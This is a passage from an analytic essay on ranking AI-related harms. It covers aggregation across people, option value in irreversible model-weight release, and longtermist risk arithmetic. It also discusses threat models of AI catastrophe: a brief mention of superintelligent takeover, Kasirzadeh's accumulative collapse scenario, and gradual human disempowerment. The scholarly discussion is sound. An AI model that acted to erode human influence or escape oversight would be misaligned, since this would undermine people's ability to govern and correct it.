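The objection to adding up these harms is that no one person suffers the total. Each user has about 30 hours of mild unease in a year, while each of the twenty loses everything. Norcross replies that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives each year but inconvenience a great many drivers. Few people think the government is obliged to impose it, and those who do must explain why the limit should be 50 rather than 30. He argues that it makes no difference that nobody can identify the victims of faster driving. A governor who kills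 the survivors of a disaster with a bomb acts just as wrongly whether or not he first records their names.

A later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), starts from risk instead. One death is better than a one in a million risk of death for each of five million people, since about five of them would die. It is also better for all five million to run that risk than for each to have a moderate headache for a day. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches.

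This argument works well if the same people face both harms. If the twenty deaths could fall on any of the ten million users, each has a two in a million risk of death, which shortens their expected life by 42 minutes. At 5 per cent, a year of unease is equivalent to losing 91 minutes, so every user would have reason to prefer that the company fix the unease. Drivers are in a similar position, because most of those who run the risk also save the time. But if only 50,000 users take the dangerous combination of drugs, each of them has a 1 in 2,500 risk of death, which shortens their expected life by almost six days. Those users have no such reason to accept the trade, and the comparison with speed limits is much weaker.

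### Refusing to add

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects adding up harms across people. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five. If David were told that five deaths are worse than one, he could fairly ask for whom they are worse, since none of the five loses more because four others die as well. Taurek writes that "suffering is not additive in this way", and that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for any of them.

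The philosopher Thomas Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion about small harms in a case quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, with a crushed hand and extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station must go off the air for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. If 100 million people are watching, together they will lose 25 million hours of football. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé 2019) explains that, on Scanlon's theory, people can reject a principle only for reasons that bear on individuals, and no viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's. Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's conviction.

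For the chatbot, Taurek would compare one uneasy user with one person who will die. He thinks we may sometimes prevent the smaller loss. For example, he would allow someone to save a stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life, because the arm's owner could permissibly make that choice. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether the owner differs from the rest of us, and there seems to be an obvious difference, since only the owner would lose the arm. But Taurek accepts that when one loss is much greater than the other, even the person with less to lose should want the other spared. This surely applies to 30 hours of unease against 40 years of life. The company should therefore fix the wrong doses, and would have the same reason to do so if they killed only one person.

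Taurek's view is hardest to accept when each person faces the same harm. If one fault will kill twenty people and another will kill one, he would toss a coin to decide which to fix, unless the company had a special obligation to someone at risk. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants that a loss may not become greater because more people suffer it, but asks why the additional people's losses should count for nothing. Taurek answers that adding up losses treats people like objects in a burning house, where five are worth five times as much as one, whereas his concern for people comes from what each of them stands to lose.

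This is a good explanation of why David may keep a drug that belongs to him. It is less convincing as advice to a company that sets a policy before anyone knows who will be harmed. If the six people in Taurek's case didn't yet know which of them would be David, a policy of saving the five would give each a five in six chance of surviving, compared with one in two if a coin toss decided, so all six would choose it. Taurek can reply only that, once everyone's position is known, David's chance under that policy is zero.

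### Adding only the claims that are close enough

Many people would save one life rather than prevent any number of headaches, but would let one person die to prevent enough cases of paralysis. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes a principle to fit both judgements, called Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim to be helped is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Under this principle, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One should then help the side whose claims that count have the greatest total strength.

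Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are strong enough to count against a stronger one by imagining each person choosing between their own claim and a stranger's, with as much self-concern as morality allows. Someone about to be paralysed may use the only treatment on himself, even if a stranger will die without it, so paralysis counts against death. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against death, however many there are.

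In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 63.9 per cent gave the pair of answers that fits this principle. Another 31.2 per cent would save the life in both cases, and only 4.9 per cent thought that enough headaches could outweigh a death. Voorhoeve warns that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers. The survey gives some evidence that the principle matches common intuitions, but it doesn't show what the company should do if those intuitions are mistaken.

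The next table applies the three views to the company's choice and to two variations on it.

| The company can prevent | Full aggregation | Taurek | Limited view (Voorhoeve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unease for ten million, or 20 deaths | Prevent the unease, if w is 5% | Prevent the deaths | Prevent the deaths |
| Paralysis for 100,000, or 20 deaths | Prevent the paralysis | Probably either | Prevent the paralysis, if 100,000 is enough |
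| 20 deaths, or one death | Prevent the 20 deaths | Toss a coin | Prevent the 20 deaths |

Critics object that the limited view makes a choice depend on options that nobody will take. Suppose one can save either a thousand people from paralysis or a billion people from losing a finger, and that the lost fingers add up to the greater harm. On the limited view, one should save the fingers. But if one could also save one person from death, and a lost finger is too slight to count against a death, the billion claims are disregarded and one should prevent the paralysis. The option of saving one person from death changes which group one should help, even though that person is not saved in either case.

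Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality has the same feature. Someone with a spare room may decline to take in an asylum seeker, because duty does not require that much generosity. If an old friend then asks for the room, which the owner had promised them, the owner may no longer keep it empty but may give it to the asylum seeker instead of the friend. The promise thus changes what the owner may do even if it is not kept. The analogy makes the pattern less strange, but a company using the limited view would still have to know every fault it could repair before it could rank any two.

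Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems spend money on minor ailments while people die of serious ones, and that this causes little protest. Voorhoeve answers that a minor ailment sometimes turns into a grave one, as when a cold leads to a lung infection, and that these grave cases count in favor of treating it. He adds that the public was outraged in 1990 when officials in Oregon ranked capping teeth above treating appendicitis.

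The point about colds could reverse the limited view's conclusion about the chatbot. If one in 100,000 of the uneasy users developed severe depression as a result, 100 people would have claims that might count against the twenty deaths. An average of five uneasy minutes would hide these cases, so the company would need to know how its worst-affected users fare before it could apply the view.

### When the harm would reach everyone

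The widest scope includes people who don't exist yet. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors could rebuild, and civilisation might continue for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable.

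Bostrom put numbers on this in his 2013 paper. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and each lives for about a century, the future could contain

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times as much as saving a million people. From this he derived the rule of thumb that people who want to do good should above all maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. By the same calculation, a project that lowered the risk of extinction by only three in 10¹⁵ would rank above repairing the fault that kills twenty people. The calculation relies on full aggregation, so anyone persuaded by Taurek will reject the step that multiplies the number of lives by the reduction in risk.

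Others object to counting people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. With 8.2 billion people alive, the war with survivors kills about 8.1 billion, and the war that kills everyone adds only 82 million deaths. The greater difference is then between peace and the war with survivors, whereas Parfit believed it was between the two wars. Extinction is still the worst outcome, but only slightly worse than the war with survivors.

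Parfit answered with the non-identity problem. A government that uses up the country's resources also changes who meets whom and which children are born. Two centuries later, nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. If their lives are poor but still worth living, the policy made none of them worse off, so on a strict person-affecting view there is nothing wrong with it. This is a serious difficulty for the strict view, but it doesn't follow that a life that never begins is as great a loss as one that ends early. Bostrom's figure depends on that stronger claim.

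The charge of fanaticism is that a remote chance can always win if the prize is large enough. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a project with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction has an expected value of 10,000 lives, so it would rank above one that is certain to save 9,000. Critics think such rankings are mistaken, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that rejecting them also has unwelcome consequences. It looks sensible to exchange a guaranteed benefit for one that is very slightly less likely but vastly larger. Each further exchange of this kind looks sensible too, but enough of them lead to a minute chance of an immense benefit. Anyone who wants to avoid that result must refuse one of the exchanges or give up transitivity, much as with Norcross's headaches.

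A ranking of projects depends on how much each one would change the chance of extinction. For a single project that change may well be tiny, even if some defenders are right that the chance itself isn't.

David Thorstad accepts large numbers of future people for the sake of argument and disputes the arithmetic. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point sounds modest, but in Bostrom's calculation it means the risk over a billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving them all is

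(1 − r)^10,000,000.

For this to reach even one in 100 million, r must be below about two in a million in every century. A project that makes only the present century safer falls far short of that.

Thorstad's simplest model gives the value of such a project. Let each century of civilisation be worth v, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. A humanity that survives this century can then expect a future worth v/r. If a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk, it raises the chance of survival by f × r, and the gain is

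f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of civilisation, whatever the risk is. With a billion people per century, that is 500 million lives. If the risk is 10 per cent, halving it raises the chance of survival by five percentage points, which would be worth 5 × 10¹⁴ lives on Bostrom's figure, a million times as many. On Thorstad's model, a project to prevent extinction can still rank very high, but only if it reduces the risk substantially.

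Bostrom's defenders reply that the risk won't stay constant. If this is an unusually dangerous period, and the risk later falls to one in a million per century, survivors could expect about a million more centuries. Halving a 10 per cent risk now would then be worth 50,000 centuries. Thorstad doubts that the risk would fall so far and stay there. But even for someone who gives the idea only a 1 per cent chance, halving the risk is worth an expected 500 centuries, a thousand times its value on the constant-risk model. This argument is again open to the charge of fanaticism, because nearly all of the value comes from a speculative possibility.

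### Who bears the total

Two harms with the same total can also fall on people very differently. In the screening example, the model lowers the chance of an interview by one percentage point for each of 200,000 applicants, a loss of 2,000 interviews in all. Suppose everyone applies to 100 employers that use this model. Members of the disfavoured group then lose an average of one interview each, or 200,000 in total. If the model's errors were random instead, the same 200,000 lost interviews would be spread over all one million applicants, an average of a fifth of an interview each.

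Some theories of justice treat such cases differently. As Voorhoeve describes them, prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, while pluralist egalitarians care about reducing inequality as well as each person's well-being. One simple prioritarian formula adds the square roots of people's well-being. Taking 10 units from someone who has 40 then counts about 1.7 times as much as taking 10 from someone who has 100. If the disfavoured applicants were already the poorest, the biased model would do more harm on this formula than the random one, even though applicants would lose the same number of interviews under either model.

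There is a further objection based on fairness. If an employer offers a fixed number of interviews, the 2,000 that one group loses go to other applicants, so the net loss is zero. Scanlon, quoted by Munoz-Dardé, argues that people can object to a principle simply because it arbitrarily favours some claims over identical ones, whether or not it reduces their well-being. A rejected applicant could make that complaint even after finding a better job elsewhere.

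The American state laws treat fifty deaths the same whether they are spread across a country or concentrated in one small community, but the EU AI Act's criteria for high-risk uses include whether harm falls mainly on one group.

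## Ranking harms that differ in reversibility

Two harms can do the same total damage to the same people, even though one is over in a week and the other is permanent. The word "reversible" is too coarse to capture this difference. It can mean that the victim can be restored or that the cause can be withdrawn, and it doesn't specify how long recovery takes or who pays for it. The table covers these four points for five cases. One case concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

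| Case | Can anyone restore the victim? | Can anyone withdraw the cause? | How long does recovery take? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from a wrong dose | No | Yes, the company can correct the chatbot | The patient never recovers | The patient and the family, unless a court makes the company share the cost |
| Leaked personal data | In part: a bank can refund money, but nobody can restore secrecy | Rarely, once someone has copied the data | Days for a card number, a lifetime for a diagnosis | Mostly the people whose data leaked |
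| Published model weights | Publication alone has no victim | No, because copies survive | Until defences catch up with what the model can do | The victims of any misuse, and those who must defend against it |
| Lost public trust | Largely, if institutions earn it back | In part: the lies can stop, but people remember them | Years | Everyone, including honest institutions |
| Entrenched political control | In part, for those who survive it | Only if someone can remove the rulers | Possibly generations | The people who live under it, above all those who resist |

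Nobody can undo the patient's death from the overdose, but the company can correct the chatbot that afternoon and protect the next patient. Publishing the weights, by contrast, creates a hazard that nobody can remove, even if it hurts no one at first.

Whoever caused a harm can also underestimate the effort of recovery, because other people may bear it. Suppose a leak forces a million people to spend two hours each replacing their bank cards. Everyone recovers within a week, but this takes two million hours in total, or about 1,000 working years, and the company that lost the data may not compensate them for any of that time.

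Remedies differ in which of these problems they address. The UN Guiding Principles, as quoted in Shift's *Pillar 3*, list apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, sanctions and guarantees of non-repetition. Restitution and rehabilitation help restore the victim, a guarantee of non-repetition addresses the cause, and compensation often does little more than change who pays.

### What a lost choice costs

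Irreversibility can make an action worse even if it adds nothing to the size of the loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness before knowing how much people will value it untouched. Development can't be undone, so protecting the land keeps both options open. If the decision-maker expects to learn more, this gives protection an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this extra value "option value" or, more precisely, "quasi-option value". Henry (1974) reached a similar result.

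The same argument applies to releasing a model. Suppose release brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, in which case having it in circulation in the second period causes a loss of 70. Everyone learns after the first period whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Result if the model is safe (80%) | Result if it is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
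|---|---|---|---|
| Release that nobody can withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 − 70 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release that the developer can withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 | 18 |

Irreversible release is worth 20 − 14 = 6, so a developer who asks only whether release does more good than harm will release the model. But waiting is worth more, at 0.8 × 10 = 8. A release that the developer can withdraw, for instance by keeping the model on its own servers, is worth the most, at 10 + 8 = 18. The possible loss is 70 in every case, with no extra weight for being permanent. Irreversible release is worth less because the developer can no longer act on what it learns.

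In practice a withdrawal may come too late. If it prevents the loss with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing, the third choice is worth 6 + 12q. This exceeds the value of waiting when q is above one in six, so even an unreliable way of withdrawing a model has considerable value.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something in the meantime. Suppose the developer discovers the truth with probability s. A developer who still doesn't know should not release in the second period either, because the expected result would be 10 − 14 = −4. Waiting is then worth 8s, which is better than irreversible release only if s is above 75 per cent. The developer may learn very little by storing the weights unused for a year, but could learn much more by testing the model or letting a few customers use it on the developer's servers.

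The result is clearest for a yes-or-no decision. It can fail when someone chooses how much to invest and the benefits don't rise in proportion, and economists have disagreed about how often this happens. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than most people recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A developer deciding how many customers to admit is also choosing an amount, so the result may not hold. The argument gives the developer a good reason to keep the release reversible, but it doesn't prove that fewer customers are always better.

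### Rules that put irreversible harm first

Under Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, the UN human rights rule on priorities described earlier, companies should first address the impacts that are most severe or that delay would make impossible to remedy. The rule applies where the law gives no specific guidance, so a legal deadline for reporting an incident takes precedence.

Suppose a company discovers two leaks on the same morning. One exposed the chats of 5,000 users a year ago, and copies are all over the internet. The other has just put the medical chats of 500 users on a public page, which search engines will copy tonight. The older leak affects more people, but the company can help them almost as well next week, whereas it can fully protect the 500 users only today. On the option-value argument, the company should therefore deal with the new leak first, because it should start with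 the task where delay does the most harm, even if that task isn't the largest. The UN rule is less decisive because it joins "most severe" and "would make them irremediable" with "or", and does not rank one above the other.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) proposed two principles for regulators. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept a loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. That loss could be money or a year of benefits from a delayed model. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst case. Some harms fall under only one principle, such as one person's leaked diagnosis, which is irreversible but not catastrophic, or a severe recession, which may be catastrophic but reversible.

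Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for the principle. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected value of a catastrophic loss is. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Some dangers have no known probability.

In the release example, waiting is better than irreversible release if the chance of danger is above about 17 per cent, so a regulator who can say only that the chance is between 5 and 40 per cent can't tell which choice is better. But wrongly releasing could do more damage than wrongly waiting. If the true chance is 5 per cent, waiting is worse by 7 (9.5 against 16.5), while if it is 40 per cent, irreversible release is worse by 14 (−8 against 6). This supports caution without requiring the regulator to assume the worst, although a different range or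 a larger benefit could reverse the result.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, adds that people who call a loss irreversible may mean not that options are gone but that what was lost differs in kind from anything that could replace it, as when a species goes extinct. Such a loss need not be infinitely bad. This second meaning helps to explain why paying the dead patient's family doesn't seem to make up for the death, but Sunstein accepts that it doesn't point to any particular policy. It is therefore of little help to a regulator who has to choose between preventing a death and preventing a leak.

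### When everything is irreversible, including delay

Sunstein (2010) concedes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is permanent in one sense, because time runs only one way. His earlier essay gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. If every harm is irreversible in this sense, a rule that puts irreversible harms first cannot rank them.

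The human rights rule can largely meet this objection. Its test is whether anyone can put the victim in a situation at least equivalent to the earlier one, and another free afternoon is roughly equivalent to the one Jones lost. Sunstein's principle can also meet it, because an option is valuable when someone may learn something important before using it, and Jones already knows what an afternoon of tennis is worth. Both replies make irreversibility a matter of degree, so an assessor has to say what restoring an equivalent position would cost and how long it would take, rather than only label the harm irreversible.

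Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. In Sunstein's example, a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska means that people can never have the oil at the time they would otherwise have had it. The release example already counts such a loss, since waiting forfeits the first period's benefit of 10. If that benefit were 13, perhaps because the model helps doctors catch more cancers, irreversible release would be worth 9 and waiting would still be worth 8. Deaths during the delay would be as irreversible as deaths from an attack, so ranking the two harms requires comparing how many people each would affect and how likely each is.

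Sunstein describes the attitude of people who stress irreversibility as "act, then learn". For the climate, acting means cutting emissions before all the evidence is in, but the equivalent precaution for a model's weights is not to release them, which is closer to "wait and learn". Under the principle, the recommended course is the one that leaves more choices open, which isn't always the one that changes least.

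One company's caution can also fail to prevent harm if other developers publish similar models. Suppose ten developers have such models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing its weights within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A company that waits may then give up the benefits of publishing without preventing an attack. This is a good argument for agreements between developers, but a weaker one for publishing first, because an extra year without the weights still gives everyone time to prepare.

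The human rights rule also has a problem with delay, since it assumes that a quick response is harmless. If a company finds that its companion chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, switching it off immediately prevents some irreversible harm but may also cut off users in a crisis who have nobody else to talk to. It might be safer to send those users to a human helpline first, even if that takes another day.

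### Harms that people can repair one at a time

A hospital keeps its records on three computers. If one fails, staff can copy the records back from the other two. The failure is reversible only because other computers are still working, so if all three fail in the same week, the records are lost permanently.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could bring down civilisation through accumulated damage. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an existential catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "a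 single decisive event", which excludes the accumulative kind.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

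Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could trigger a collapse, but the one in her scenario is enormous. Losing power across three continents would be a disaster for any society, and it would rank very high on a grid of single events. The scenario would make a stronger case for the accumulative hypothesis if its trigger were an event a healthy society could easily survive, such as a regional blackout.

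Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since trade and travel resumed. She answers the objection that accumulated effects are too complex to predict by arguing that their complexity is a reason to monitor them. Monitoring is sensible, but until someone has found reliable warning signs, the hypothesis can't be used to estimate a probability for a ranking.

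### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could be disempowered without a triggering event or any AI system that seeks power. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after people. The closest existing case is a state that lives on oil revenue and so can give less attention to its citizens.

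Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. No step has to look like a disaster. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for the case where people remain comfortable, or even grow richer, but lose their say over what the economy produces and what governments do. In "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

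Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another, such as by voting to tax AI profits and share out the money, may only shift the problem. A government that is funded by taxes on AI profits and pays its citizens an income no longer depends on them, while they depend on it completely. Strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work because institutions need people. When institutions stop needing people, the change that causes the harm also weakens the usual means of reversing it.

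Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 10 per cent chance of escaping human influence in a given decade, and that people can win back any one of them while they still control another. The chance of losing all three in that decade is 1 in 1,000 if they fail independently, and could be as high as 1 in 10 if a single cause drives all three failures. These figures are invented, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the same incentives act on all three systems, and that influence over one helps to gain influence over the others.

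Kulveit and colleagues explain clearly how the loss could become permanent, but they give much less evidence that it will happen. They acknowledge that labour's share of American GDP has stayed close to 60 per cent for over a century, through electrification and the spread of computers, but argue that earlier machines replaced people in narrow tasks, while AI may replace them in nearly all cognitive work. This is a serious reason to expect a break with the past, but the stable share remains a reason for doubt until it starts to fall.

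### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both slow scenarios treat people as onlookers and include feedback that worsens the trend but none that slows or reverses it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

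The criticism is partly right, but it overstates how passive people are in these accounts. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it, and her scenario ends in riots and war. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss protest, but suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict and stop it. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so they are better evidence that the transition would be violent than that people could reverse it.

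Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent", but the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. If one large region kept people involved in its economy and government, others could later copy it. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to weaken such a region or force it to abandon this policy. The disagreement depends largely on whether a country can limit its use of AI and remain competitive with countries that don't, which neither paper settles.

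More resistance would not necessarily mean less risk. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". Early decisions can also be hard for a society to reverse. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and decisions about who may run a powerful model could be much harder to change than track width.

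### Why a grid of events misplaces slow harms

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. An assessor therefore can't place it on a grid of single events. Suppose a society collapses once it has more than 100 units of unrepaired damage, and 101 separate events each do one unit. The society could endure any one of these events alone, so the grid shows 101 minor harms and no catastrophe. An assessor could move the last event to the corner marked X because it caused the collapse, but it did no more damage than any of the others.

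An event's position on the grid of scope and severity applies to a particular society at a particular time, and it can change if other harms alter that society first. A country with full warehouses and a trusted government can endure a week without electricity, but the same outage may be crushing after supplies have run down and people have stopped believing official instructions.

Bostrom's grid can include slow catastrophes. His 2002 paper included "whimpers", in which humanity's potential or core values slowly erode, and a permanent loss of human influence would belong in the corner marked X however long it took. But slow catastrophes can be missed when people use the grid to sort incidents, or when legal definitions count only the harm from a single incident, because the events that lead to the final outcome all look minor.

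A better ranking would place a small harm higher if it damages the means of repairing other harms. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 10,000 people that they can't appeal against a benefits decision. This error deserves a higher rank than the lost payments alone would give it, because officials also discover other mistakes through appeals. To track any wider loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the complexity of laws. They say researchers still have to work out the level at which people would critically lose influence.
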